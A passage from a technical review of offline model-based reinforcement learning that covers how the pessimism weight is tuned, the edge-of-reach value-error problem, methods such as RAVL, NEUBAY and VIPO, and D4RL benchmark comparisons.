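A user cannot choose λ by picking the value that gives the highest return in the learned model. Raising λ lowers the penalised return of every policy that has some uncertainty, so λ = 0 always gives the highest return. Removing the penalty before comparing the policies does not help, because a perfect planner also achieves its highest unpenalised model return with λ = 0. In the earlier two-plan example, λ = 0 leads to the risky plan, with a model return of 9, and λ = 5 leads to the safe plan, with a model return of 5, so the user would select the risky plan even if it failed completely in reality.

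*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* shows the same difficulty in a sweep of the penalty weight λ on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It trained policies with a MOPO-style penalty on data from an expert controller. With λ at or below 0.5, the policies exploited the model's errors to earn high imagined rewards. At λ = 1, the imagined reward rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and training progress agreed well with the final evaluation.

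Most researchers have tuned the penalty weight and rollout length by testing trained policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do. The original MOPO search did this, Kidambi and colleagues did it for MOReL, and Lu and colleagues' search relied on it much more heavily. A less visible form of tuning is to save several versions of a policy during training and report the one with the best real return. Lu and colleagues instead averaged results over the last ten training iterations, and they note that some earlier papers do not make clear how they chose the results they reported.

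Jackson and colleagues distinguish zero-shot offline learning, in which the user trains one policy and deploys it, from methods that train several policies and test them online before deployment. They find that many offline papers implicitly use the second approach. Because papers allow different amounts of testing, their scores depend on the tuning budget as well as the algorithm and are often not directly comparable.

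A larger budget for online evaluations can change which method appears better. Suppose method A always scores 60, while method B scores 90 with a quarter of its settings and 20 with the rest. If the user can test only one randomly chosen setting, B averages 37.5. If the user can test eight and keep the best, B averages 83. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found such a reversal in published results, where the order of CRR and BREMEN changed once the budget reached eight evaluations.

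Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol that makes the budget explicit. A method must use the same range for each setting on every dataset. The researcher samples combinations of settings from these ranges, trains a policy with each combination, and records many episodes per policy. A simulated user then divides a limited number of test episodes among eight of the policies. The user follows an upper confidence bound rule, which picks the policy with the highest sum of its average return so far and a bonus that is larger for policies with fewer tests. After each test episode, the protocol reports the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. Each test is a single episode, so the result also reflects the risk of choosing a policy that was just lucky.

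Model-based methods can also gain knowledge of the environment outside the tuning process. Jackson and colleagues point out that earlier methods copied the rules for ending an episode from the target environment. For a walking robot, such a rule can end the episode when the robot falls. They did the same to keep their results comparable, but consider it an unrealistic advantage. Without this rule, a fallen robot might keep collecting rewards in the learned model.

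### COMBO's offline rule

Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that tuning with real rollouts contradicts the main aim of offline learning. For COMBO, they choose the setting with the lowest R from a few candidates. R is the term that the penalty strength β multiplies in the critic's loss, and it equals the critic's average value on imagined data minus its average value on recorded data. A high R suggests that the critic overestimates unfamiliar state-action pairs. They use this rule to choose β, the fraction f of real data, the learning rates, the imagined states in the penalty and the policy that generates rollouts.

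For β, they compared R with the real score on nine datasets. Four of them show the pattern:

| Dataset | R, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 0.5 | R, β = 5 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 28.9 | 55.1 | 283.9 | 9.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −705.6 | 111.1 | −64.1 | 75.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 51.5 | 1.9 | −1,991.2 | 81.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | −788.3 | 10.3 | −3,891.4 | 103.3 |

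The β with the lower R scored higher in all nine comparisons. The rule chose β = 0.5 on five of the nine datasets, even though a larger β puts more weight on reducing R. The rule may work partly by detecting critics whose values have diverged. In a test of which states to penalise on Walker2d's medium dataset, one option had an R of 14,617 and scored 1.8, while the other had an R of −1,991 and scored 81.9.

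The rule ranks settings for one dataset but does not show whether the best of them is good enough to use. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, an R of −788 came with a score of 10.3, while on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, an R of 28.9 came with a score of 55.1. The evidence for β compares only two values on each dataset. The paper's text recommends β = 5 for Hopper's medium-expert data and β = 0.5 for all HalfCheetah data, but the results in its table favour the opposite choice in both cases, though only very slightly for HalfCheetah.

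Yu, Kumar and colleagues used MOPO's default rollout lengths instead of applying the rule. Those defaults had been chosen using real returns, so COMBO's tuning was not completely offline. They acknowledge that they found no offline scheme that gives one setting for all datasets, and no automatic way to choose f from the model's error.

### Choosing settings from the ensemble's predictions

A more general offline procedure comes from Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their tuning method, TOReL, works with existing algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL. It uses the posterior information loss (PIL), the average KL divergence between the real outcomes and those predicted by a model drawn from the learner's belief. For Gaussian models it splits into two parts:

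PIL = squared error of the average prediction + variance of the models' predictions

Both parts are divided by twice the predicted noise variance. TOReL first chooses settings for the dynamics model and the ensemble that make the PIL small and keep its two parts roughly equal. If the average prediction is off by 0.3 but the models differ from their average by only 0.1, the error part is nine times the variance part, so the ensemble is too confident. TOReL then chooses the planner's settings by training a policy with each candidate, running it in the sampled models and comparing the median returns.

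Fellows and colleagues show that a Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises the average return over the belief, falls short of the best policy by at most

2R √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ)))

where R is the largest possible difference between two returns and the PIL is the largest for any policy. With γ = 0.99 and R = 100, a PIL of 0.0001 gives a limit of about 20, while a PIL of 0.01 gives 159, which guarantees nothing. The bound also needs the PIL on the states that every possible policy would visit, whereas the algorithm estimates the error from the dataset. A model can therefore have a low estimated PIL and still be wrong where a new policy goes.

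Choosing λ by the median return has a related weakness, because the median can expose a policy that exploits only a few of the models but not one that exploits an error they all share. Fellows and colleagues accept that the median is not an accurate estimate of the real return for methods such as MOPO, and use it only to rank settings. In their experiments, TOReL matched or outperformed selection based on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that other policies collected. Without using any real episodes, TOReL also performed about as well as or better than the online bandit from Jackson and colleagues' protocol. When they predicted real returns for SOReL, their own Bayesian algorithm, the error was less than a quarter of a standard evaluation method's. They tested SOReL in five environments, using datasets they had collected to cover a wide range of states and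 actions, so this accuracy may not carry over to narrow datasets.

### Changing the degree of pessimism online

If the policy will keep learning after deployment, the λ with the best offline score may not be the best choice. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that balance predicted return and model uncertainty differently. The most pessimistic policy had the highest return when the online task was the same as the offline one, but the most optimistic policy did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. This pattern recurred in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality. The optimistic policy probably did better after the change because it explores more, which helps when the old data no longer describe the task well.

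Finding the best λ for a new task would require repeated offline training and online fine-tuning. The paper's method, HiP3, instead trains a pool of policies offline with different balances between return and uncertainty. During online learning, a contextual bandit chooses a policy from the pool at each step based on the current state, and the algorithm keeps training that policy. HiP3 had the best average performance on both the original and the changed tasks.

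HiP3 treats return and uncertainty as separate objectives because varying λ may miss some useful policies. Suppose three policies have model returns of 100, 60 and 40, and total uncertainties of 10, 6 and 0. The middle policy is less uncertain than the first and has a higher return than the last, but it never has the highest penalised return, whatever the value of λ. The first policy scores higher than it when λ is below 10, and the last scores higher when λ is above about 3.3.

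This limitation matters less if the agent can choose between policies at random. Choosing between the first and last policies by coin flip at the start of each episode gives an average return of 70 and an average uncertainty of 5, both better than the middle policy's. The advantage of HiP3's pool may therefore come mainly from the agent being able to change policies after new data arrive.

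## Value errors at the end of short rollouts, and doing without a penalty

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned dynamics model with the real simulator, and the policies became much worse on most datasets. The standard account of pessimism attributes the failures of offline model-based learning to errors in the dynamics model, but if that were the whole explanation, a perfect model would need no penalty.

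### Training with the true dynamics

The rest of the procedure stayed the same. A perfect model of a deterministic robot has no error and no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero, and their shared procedure reduces to MBPO on fixed data. The table gives normalised scores over six training runs. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
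|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
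| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

In practice, a user with a perfect simulator would run full episodes in it, which is ordinary online learning. The experiment is useful as a diagnosis because, with an exact model, the algorithm differs from online learning only in starting rollouts at dataset states and cutting them off after a few steps, so the cause must lie there.

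The result applies less clearly to MOReL and COMBO, two of the methods that Sims and colleagues criticise. MOReL originally ran imagined episodes of up to 500 steps, so it did not truncate them in the same way. COMBO lowers values according to data density, so its penalty would not vanish with a perfect model.

### States that only the last step can reach

An h-step rollout visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_h. Each transition (s, a, r, s′) updates the critic at s, with a target that includes the critic's value at s′. The final state s_h appears only as a next state. This is harmless if other rollouts reach the same state at an earlier step, because they provide transitions that start there.

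Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if a rollout can reach it at the final step, h, but no policy could reach it sooner. The algorithm uses the critic's value for such a state in its targets but never updates that value. With one-step rollouts, every imagined next state outside the dataset is edge-of-reach.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with three states, A, B and C. The dataset contains only A, rollouts last two steps, and γ = 0.9. The robot can stay in A and earn 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10. It can also walk from A to B and on to C, but it earns nothing on the way or after reaching C. The model is exact, but every rollout ends before the robot can act in C, and the critic's network happens to give C a value of 50.

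1. The transition from B to C sets the value of walking on from B to 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.
2. The transition from A to B sets the value of leaving A to 0 + 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.
3. Since 40.5 is more than 10, the policy leaves A, and its real return falls from 10 to 0.

Three-step rollouts would fix this, because they include a step that starts in C. Each update from that step multiplies C's value by 0.9, taking it from 50 to 45 and then to 40.5. The value eventually falls to zero, and the robot then stays in A.

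An error ε in the value at the end of an h-step rollout adds an error of γ^(h−t) ε to the value at step t. With γ = 0.99 and h = 5, about 95% of the error reaches the start. Overestimates and underestimates both spread, but the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so overestimates come to dominate.

The values can also grow without limit, because one network represents the values of all states. Suppose the network always extrapolates C's value as 1.2 times B's. Each round of updates then multiplies B's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so after 100 rounds B's value is about 2,200 times as large.

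### Evidence that this happens

On Walker2d's medium-expert data, training with a learned model and no penalty pushed the critic's values above 10¹⁰, although the model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah medium and Hopper medium-replay, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

If no reward exceeds 10, no policy can have a return above 1,000 at γ = 0.99, however wrong the model's transitions are. Values in the billions must therefore come from bootstrapping and not directly from model exploitation. Model errors could still do harm once the values were stable.

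Sims and colleagues then reproduced the failure on a simple problem where they could intervene. An agent moves on a plane, and each action is added to its position. Rollouts use the exact dynamics, start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The return rose for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to direct the agent toward positions it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs the agent reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

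When the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, training succeeded, even though this changed the values of just 0.4% of states over training. This is the best causal evidence for their explanation. They had no correct values to insert on D4RL, so the evidence there is the true-dynamics experiment and the size of the rewards.

### RAVL: taking the lowest of several critics

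Reach-aware value learning (RAVL) drops the dynamics penalty and trains N critics from different starting weights. All of them learn from the same target:

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′,a′)

The critics tend to agree where they have training data, so taking the minimum changes little there. If three critics value a familiar state at 48, 50 and 51, the target uses 48. At an edge-of-reach state they may give 20, 50 and 90, and the target uses 20. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the critics diverse. It uses ten critics on every D4RL dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needs 30. RAVL strengthens a safeguard already in SAC, which takes the lower of two critics' values.

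RAVL performs about equally well with the learned and the true dynamics. The comparison with the penalised methods slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues re-tuned its weight on critic diversity for the true dynamics, while the penalised methods no longer had a working penalty to tune. This advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

RAVL is still pessimistic because it uses the lowest of many value estimates. Its critics come from EDAC, a model-free method that does the same. EDAC trains on the dataset, so it penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. RAVL trains on rollouts that contain the current policy's actions, so its critics' estimates differ mainly for states that rollouts reach only at the end. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the data. RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah medium, compared with 65.9 for EDAC, but EDAC scored higher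 on Hopper medium, with 101.6 against 90.6.

### What the penalties were correcting

Sims and colleagues suggest that, if edge-of-reach states are the main problem, penalties on model error worked by accident. Model uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the dataset, and edge-of-reach states also tend to be far from the dataset, so penalizing uncertainty discourages the policy from visiting them.

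To test this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance across RAVL's critics. The correlations were positive but modest, at 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium, so the penalty accounts for 7% to 24% of the variation in critic disagreement. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the correlations are too weak to show that preventing bootstrap errors is all the penalty does.

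The explanation would also help account for why penalties based on imperfect error estimates work, since a penalty may not need to be precise if it mainly keeps the policy near the data.

Sims and colleagues limit their claim to benchmarks where the dynamics models are already accurate over short rollouts. Elsewhere, they suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty, because model errors and edge-of-reach errors may occur together. They did this on V-D4RL, where the agent sees camera images, and found that keeping a penalty with a weight of 10 worked better than removing it. RAVL averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the base algorithm, but most individual results varied widely between runs.

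### Longer rollouts reduce the weight of the final value

Another remedy is to make rollouts long enough that the value at the end hardly matters. For a rollout of h steps, the target at the first state is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γʰ Q(s_h,a_h)

The rewards come from the model, and only the last term depends on the critic's guess. The table shows how much of an error of 1,000 in that guess reaches the first state when γ = 0.99:

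| Rollout length h | γʰ | Error at the first state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 990 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 951 |
| 64 | 0.526 | 526 |
| 256 | 0.076 | 76 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 6 |

States near the end of the rollout still receive almost all of the error. But with long rollouts, many of these states also appear early in other rollouts, which can correct the error.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the analysis of Sims and colleagues to policies with memory, and bounds the total error at the first state by

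Σ γʲ δⱼ + γʰ ε

where ε is the error in the final value and the δⱼ are the critic's fitting errors along the rollout. The bound compares the critic with the policy's value in the learned model, not in the real environment. It therefore leaves out model error, which usually accumulates as rollouts get longer.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off and addresses it by changing the model. Its method, MAC, uses a model that predicts the state after a sequence of n actions, called an action chunk. With chunks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout takes 10 predictions instead of 100, so errors have fewer opportunities to accumulate. MAC has no uncertainty penalty. Instead, a network that imitates the dataset proposes several action chunks and the policy picks the one with the highest estimated value, which restricts the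 policy to actions similar to the recorded ones. Park and colleagues report that MAC outperformed other offline model-based methods, especially on long tasks, with datasets of up to 100 million transitions.

### The case for exploring: a two-armed bandit

The NEUBAY algorithm, short for "neutral Bayesian", removes both the penalty and the restriction to familiar actions. The NEUBAY paper argues for this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability. For arm 0, that probability is 0.5. The dataset has 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. An ensemble trained on it disagrees roughly ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0.

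With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses arm 0 and gets an average reward of 0.5, even if arm 1 gives a reward almost every time. NEUBAY instead maximises the average return over all the models in the ensemble, using a policy that remembers the current episode so far. Arm 1 is good in some of the models and bad in others, so the best plan is to try it and then decide whether to keep choosing it.

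Suppose this agent spends 5 of its 100 pulls testing arm 1 and then always picks the better arm. If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.01, the agent averages 0.476, which is 0.024 less than the cautious policy. If the probability is 0.99, the agent averages 0.99, which is 0.49 more. The paper's experiments also show a slight loss when the unseen arm is worse and a large gain when it is much better.

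This argument requires a policy with memory. A policy that ignores the history cannot learn from the first few pulls, so it has to commit to the arm with the higher predicted average or mix the two at random. The argument also assumes that a bad trial does little harm. If one pull of arm 1 could destroy the robot, the cautious policy might be right, and the paper acknowledges that users in safety-critical settings may want to restore the penalty.

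The paper also argues this using the finer coverage coefficient from Uehara and Sun's worst-case guarantee, the largest ratio of path error to data error among the candidate models. Suppose one model has errors of 0.04 on the path and 0.01 on the data, while another has errors of 0.5 and 0. The second ratio is infinite, so the worst-case guarantee provides no useful bound. If the belief gives the models weights of 90% and 10%, the average errors are 0.086 and 0.009, and their ratio is only 9.6. The paper proves that on some problems the Bayesian policy outperforms the worst-case policy by a margin that depends on the gap between these coefficients. The proof uses a constructed pair of bandits, so it does not show how often this happens with real datasets.

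SOReL, the Bayesian algorithm from Fellows and colleagues, has the same objective and also trains a policy with memory. Under standard regularity conditions, they show that its shortfall from the best policy shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of transitions, the best possible rate. They acknowledge that methods tailored to the standard benchmarks, where the data cover little of the state space, can outperform it there.

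### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a point in a recorded episode and give the policy the history up to that point.
2. Pick one model and use it for the whole rollout. MBPO picks a new model at every step, but a policy can only work out from experience which model it is in if the model stays the same.
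3. Continue until the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated robot falls, or the episode reaches its time limit.
4. Train the actor and the critic on the recorded history and the imagined steps together.

The threshold is the largest disagreement at any state and action in the dataset. When disagreement exceeds it during a rollout, NEUBAY stops the rollout and bootstraps from the critic's value, whereas MOReL assigns a large negative reward at that point. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length ranged from 64 to 512 steps across tasks, and the maximum ranged from 256 to 1,000.

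Rollouts this long require a stable model. NEUBAY applies layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size and so limits how far a prediction can move the state in one step. The total movement then grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Across 18 combinations of training and evaluation data, the largest errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

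### Restoring the penalty and shortening the rollouts

The NEUBAY paper also reports results with the penalty added back. It divides the disagreement by its average over the dataset, so a penalty weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward when a state and action have average uncertainty. NeoRL is a benchmark with the same robots as D4RL but narrower data. The AntMaze row covers the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero.

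| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The D4RL averages at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2 are similar, but the scores on individual datasets differ widely. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 increased the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and reduced it on Walker2d medium from 106.4 to 77.9. Across the 11 datasets other than Hopper medium, the average fell from 82.5 to 78.1. Picking the best weight for each dataset afterwards would give an average of 86.8, with nearly all of the gain over λ = 0 coming from Hopper medium and Hopper random. A penalty can therefore still be very useful, but no single weight helped on every dataset.

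This comparison favours having no penalty because the researchers tuned two other settings for each dataset with λ = 0 and left them unchanged when they added the penalty. They chose those settings by testing policies in the real environment, as in most of this literature.

The pattern across datasets partly supports the bandit argument, because caution lowered scores less when the data already contained good behaviour. A weight of 5 reduced the score from 34.1 to 0 on Walker2d random and from 37.0 to 1.2 on HalfCheetah random, but reduced the medium-expert scores by only 5 to 13 points.

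Rollout length mattered more than the penalty. The next table gives D4RL averages without a penalty, for different stopping rules:

| Where rollouts stop | Average score |
|---|---|
| Largest disagreement in the dataset | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile of disagreement | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

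A 90th-percentile threshold rejects 10% of the recorded state-action pairs, so a rollout that resembled the data would stop after about ten steps on average. In practice, the threshold gave rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps, similar to those of earlier methods. The critic's estimates then rose far above the real returns, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. HalfCheetah was again much less affected. With ten-step rollouts on medium-expert data, it still scored 98.7, while Hopper scored 3.2. This may be because Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so pursuing an overestimated value reduces the return more there.

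These results show that NEUBAY cannot use short rollouts, but not that short rollouts fail in general, because the ablation tested them without a penalty. ADM-v2, a concurrent method that the paper discusses, runs full 1,000-step rollouts with a penalty. Long rollouts help it most when the penalty is strong, and very long ones can make it worse when the penalty is weak.

Memory contributed less than the bandit example might suggest. Replacing the policy with one that takes only the current state as input lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On most of these tasks, NEUBAY's performance therefore seems to come more from long rollouts and good models than from adapting during the episode. On AntMaze, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

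### Narrow data and the remaining safeguards

NEUBAY does worst on datasets with narrow coverage. Across the paper's 33 datasets, it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, 5 of 11 with low quality, and only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. The paper suggests that the ensemble may approximate a true Bayesian belief poorly when coverage is narrow. The D4RL average rose from 65.9 with five models to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100, but adding models cannot remove an error that all of them share.

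Across all six AntMaze datasets, NEUBAY averaged 28.9 and LEQ averaged 64.9. NEUBAY almost never reached the goal in the large mazes. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, so a policy that never gets there in its imagined rollouts has no reward to learn from. NEUBAY often stayed near the start or ran into walls. Adding a penalty made the results worse, which suggests that overconfidence was not the main problem.

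NEUBAY also keeps several protections against overestimation. The most important is the uncertainty threshold, which still decides how far the policy can explore in the model. A threshold can work with a less precise estimate than a penalty needs, because the estimate only has to separate severe errors from the rest. However, the threshold depends on the single most uncertain transition in the dataset. Moving it to the 99.9th percentile, which excludes one recorded transition in a thousand, lowered the D4RL score by 10.5 points. The runs with a fixed length of 256 steps come closest to a test without any uncertainty estimate, and they still averaged 70.6.

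The critic provides another safeguard. NEUBAY trains ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each target, a milder version of RAVL's minimum. The paper treats this as a way to stabilise training, not as explicit pessimism. With standard SAC instead, the D4RL average fell to 70.3 with long rollouts and to 23.6 with the 90th-percentile threshold. Real data also carried at least half the weight in the training loss on 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 5% of each batch in MOPO. The paper describes this weighting as soft regularisation that keeps the policy from relying too heavily on the model.

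## Benchmark results and what they compare

The best average score on the 12 D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d has more than doubled since MOPO appeared in 2020. Much of the early rise came from better settings and newer data, so published averages are a poor guide to which form of pessimism works best.

### Published averages

Most of the averages below come from the 2026 comparison in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The MOReL average comes from *VIPO*, and the top row is the average of the scores that Yu and colleagues originally published.

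| Method | Year | Average | Form of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, original | 2020 | 36.7 | Penalty on predicted spread |
| MOReL | 2020 | 64.4 | HALT cutoff |
| COMBO | 2021 | 66.8 | Lower values on imagined data |
| RAMBO | 2022 | 68.9 | Model trained against the policy |
| MOPO, rerun | 2023 | 70.3 | Penalty on predicted spread |
| MOBILE | 2023 | 80.0 | Penalty on disagreement between Bellman targets |
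| SUMO | 2025 | 81.5 | Penalty on distance from recorded transitions |
| NEUBAY | 2026 | 80.1 | No penalty |
| VIPO | 2026 | 83.6 | MOBILE's penalty, with a differently trained model |

For comparison, the model-free methods CQL and EDAC average 61.6 and 76.0. VIPO has the highest average, but PhyB, another 2026 method, scored higher on Hopper medium (109.4 versus 107.7) and Walker2d medium (95.5 versus 93.1).

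MOPO's score of 70.3 comes from Sun and colleagues, who retuned and retrained it as a baseline for MOBILE. They used D4RL's later "v2" datasets instead of the "v0" datasets used in the original paper. The two releases can differ considerably. Walker2d's medium-replay dataset had 100,930 transitions in the original release, but *VIPO* lists 301,698 for the version it uses. MOPO's score on that dataset rose from 39.0 to 85.6.

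The data and the settings both changed, so these scores do not show how much each contributed. Tuning could explain most of the change, because Lu and colleagues' search had already raised a MOPO-style method's score from 34.2 to 65.2 on the older data. Their starting score is close to the published 36.7, which suggests that reimplementation alone made little difference.

The rerun raised MOPO's average by 34 points, more than the 13 points that now separate it from VIPO. MOBILE is almost 10 points ahead of the rerun MOPO, but about two thirds of that lead comes from two datasets, Hopper medium and Hopper medium-expert.

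The leading methods are only a few points apart, and training lengths differed. MOPO, MOBILE and VIPO trained for 3 million steps, NEUBAY for 2 million and SUMO for 1 million. Scores reported for the same method can also vary between papers. *VIPO* and the NEUBAY paper both cite RAMBO's original publication, but they give it averages of 67.7 and 68.9 and differ by more than 11 points on two Walker2d datasets. Claims of a record also depend on which baselines are included. The NEUBAY paper reports a record of 34.1 on Walker2d random, but its table omits MOReL, which had a published score of 37.3.

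### VIPO: the same planner with a different model

VIPO, short for value function inconsistency penalised offline reinforcement learning, changes how the dynamics model learns. It estimates the behaviour policy's value in two ways. V_d comes from bootstrapping on the recorded transitions, and V_m from bootstrapping on rewards and next states that the model generates. With enough data and an accurate model, the two should agree. VIPO therefore adds their squared difference to the usual likelihood loss:

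−E_D[log T̂(s′,r|s,a)] + w E[(V_d(s) − V_m(s))²]

If V_d is 50 and V_m is 60, the extra term makes the model less likely to predict outcomes with high estimated returns. But the weight w is only 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so this gap adds at most 0.0001 to the loss. The term probably matters only when the gap is much larger.

The *VIPO* experiments combine this model with existing planners, meaning the part of each method that trains the policy. Together with the earlier results for ordinary models, they give a two-by-two comparison of D4RL averages:

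| Planner | Ordinary model | VIPO's model |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 83.6 |

The new model adds about 4 points with either planner, while switching from MOPO's planner to MOBILE's adds 9 or 10 points with either model. The planners also differ in their settings, so the larger gain is not due to the penalty formula alone.

VIPO's model reduced the average prediction error on held-out transitions by about 30%, from 0.173 to 0.121. More than half of this reduction came from the HalfCheetah medium dataset, and across the other 11 datasets the error fell by about 17%. The held-out transitions came from the same datasets as the training data, so the test does not measure accuracy on the transitions a new policy would produce.

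Another experiment removed data around 1,000 state-action pairs in Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, up to 49,952 transitions. An uncertainty estimate should rise at those pairs as the data disappear. MOPO's estimator rose when applied to VIPO's model but hardly changed with the ordinary model. VIPO still needs enough data for a useful V_d. With extremely poor coverage, the extra term could bias the model.

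### With and without the penalty

The 2020 MOPO paper also reports results for MBPO, which has no penalty, and comparing the two gives a rough measure of what the penalty contributed. Across the 12 datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5. MOPO scored higher on every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO 9.7. MOPO used λ = 1 on both of these datasets, and both methods used five-step rollouts. The higher score on each dataset varied widely across the six training runs, with a standard deviation of 34.5 for MBPO on Hopper and 38.0 for MOPO on HalfCheetah.

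Lu and colleagues' retuned version reached 105.8 on the same Hopper dataset with the same uncertainty estimator, so the original Hopper result does not show that pessimism is harmful there. The original penalty may have been too weak, or the rollouts too short.

MBPO is also not exactly MOPO without its penalty. In their ablation, Yu and colleagues tested both MBPO and a version of MOPO with the penalty removed, and the average returns differ:

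| Task | MOPO | MOPO with a disagreement penalty | MOPO without a penalty | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 | 5,598 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 | 1,022 |
| halfcheetah-jump | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 | 2,971 |
| ant-angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 | 14 |

The penalty accounts for none of MOPO's lead over MBPO on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and a little over half of it on Walker2d's, although the variation between runs on Walker2d is about as large as the effect. The penalty's benefit is clearest on ant-angle, where both unpenalised methods failed. On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO without the penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625, so its average is a poor indication of how a typical run performed.

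How much pessimism helps also depends on the rest of the algorithm. RAMBO's adversarial term raised its D4RL average by 11 points, while small penalties left NEUBAY's average almost unchanged.

### Which data favour which methods

The table gives averages over the three robots. BRAC-v is an early model-free method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy.

| Dataset type | MBPO, 2020 | MOPO, 2020 | BRAC-v, 2020 | MOPO, rerun | EDAC | VIPO |
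|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 14.6 | 20.2 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| medium | 15.3 | 29.4 | 53.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| medium-replay | 39.8 | 53.2 | 15.9 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 95.1 |
| medium-expert | 24.4 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 95.1 | 110.6 | 113.6 |

In 2020, relative to the model-free methods, MOPO did best on the varied medium-replay data and worst on the medium data. Yu and colleagues suggested that the narrow range of actions in the medium data made it harder to learn a model that generalises.

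The later scores show a weaker form of this pattern. The rerun MOPO is slightly ahead of EDAC on medium-replay data and clearly behind it on medium data. VIPO is ahead of EDAC on all four data types, so a model-based method can now score well on these robots even with narrow data. Random data remain difficult for every method in the table.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

To build halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, Yu and colleagues trained SAC to run forward for a million steps, kept all the data it collected, and recalculated the rewards for each new task. The halfcheetah-jump reward adds 15 times the body's height above its starting position, so a height of 0.2 above the start adds 3 points per step.

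On the jumping task, MOPO's average return was more than twice the best logged trajectory's return of 1,809. On ant-angle, MOPO's average return was only about 9% higher than that of the best logged trajectory.

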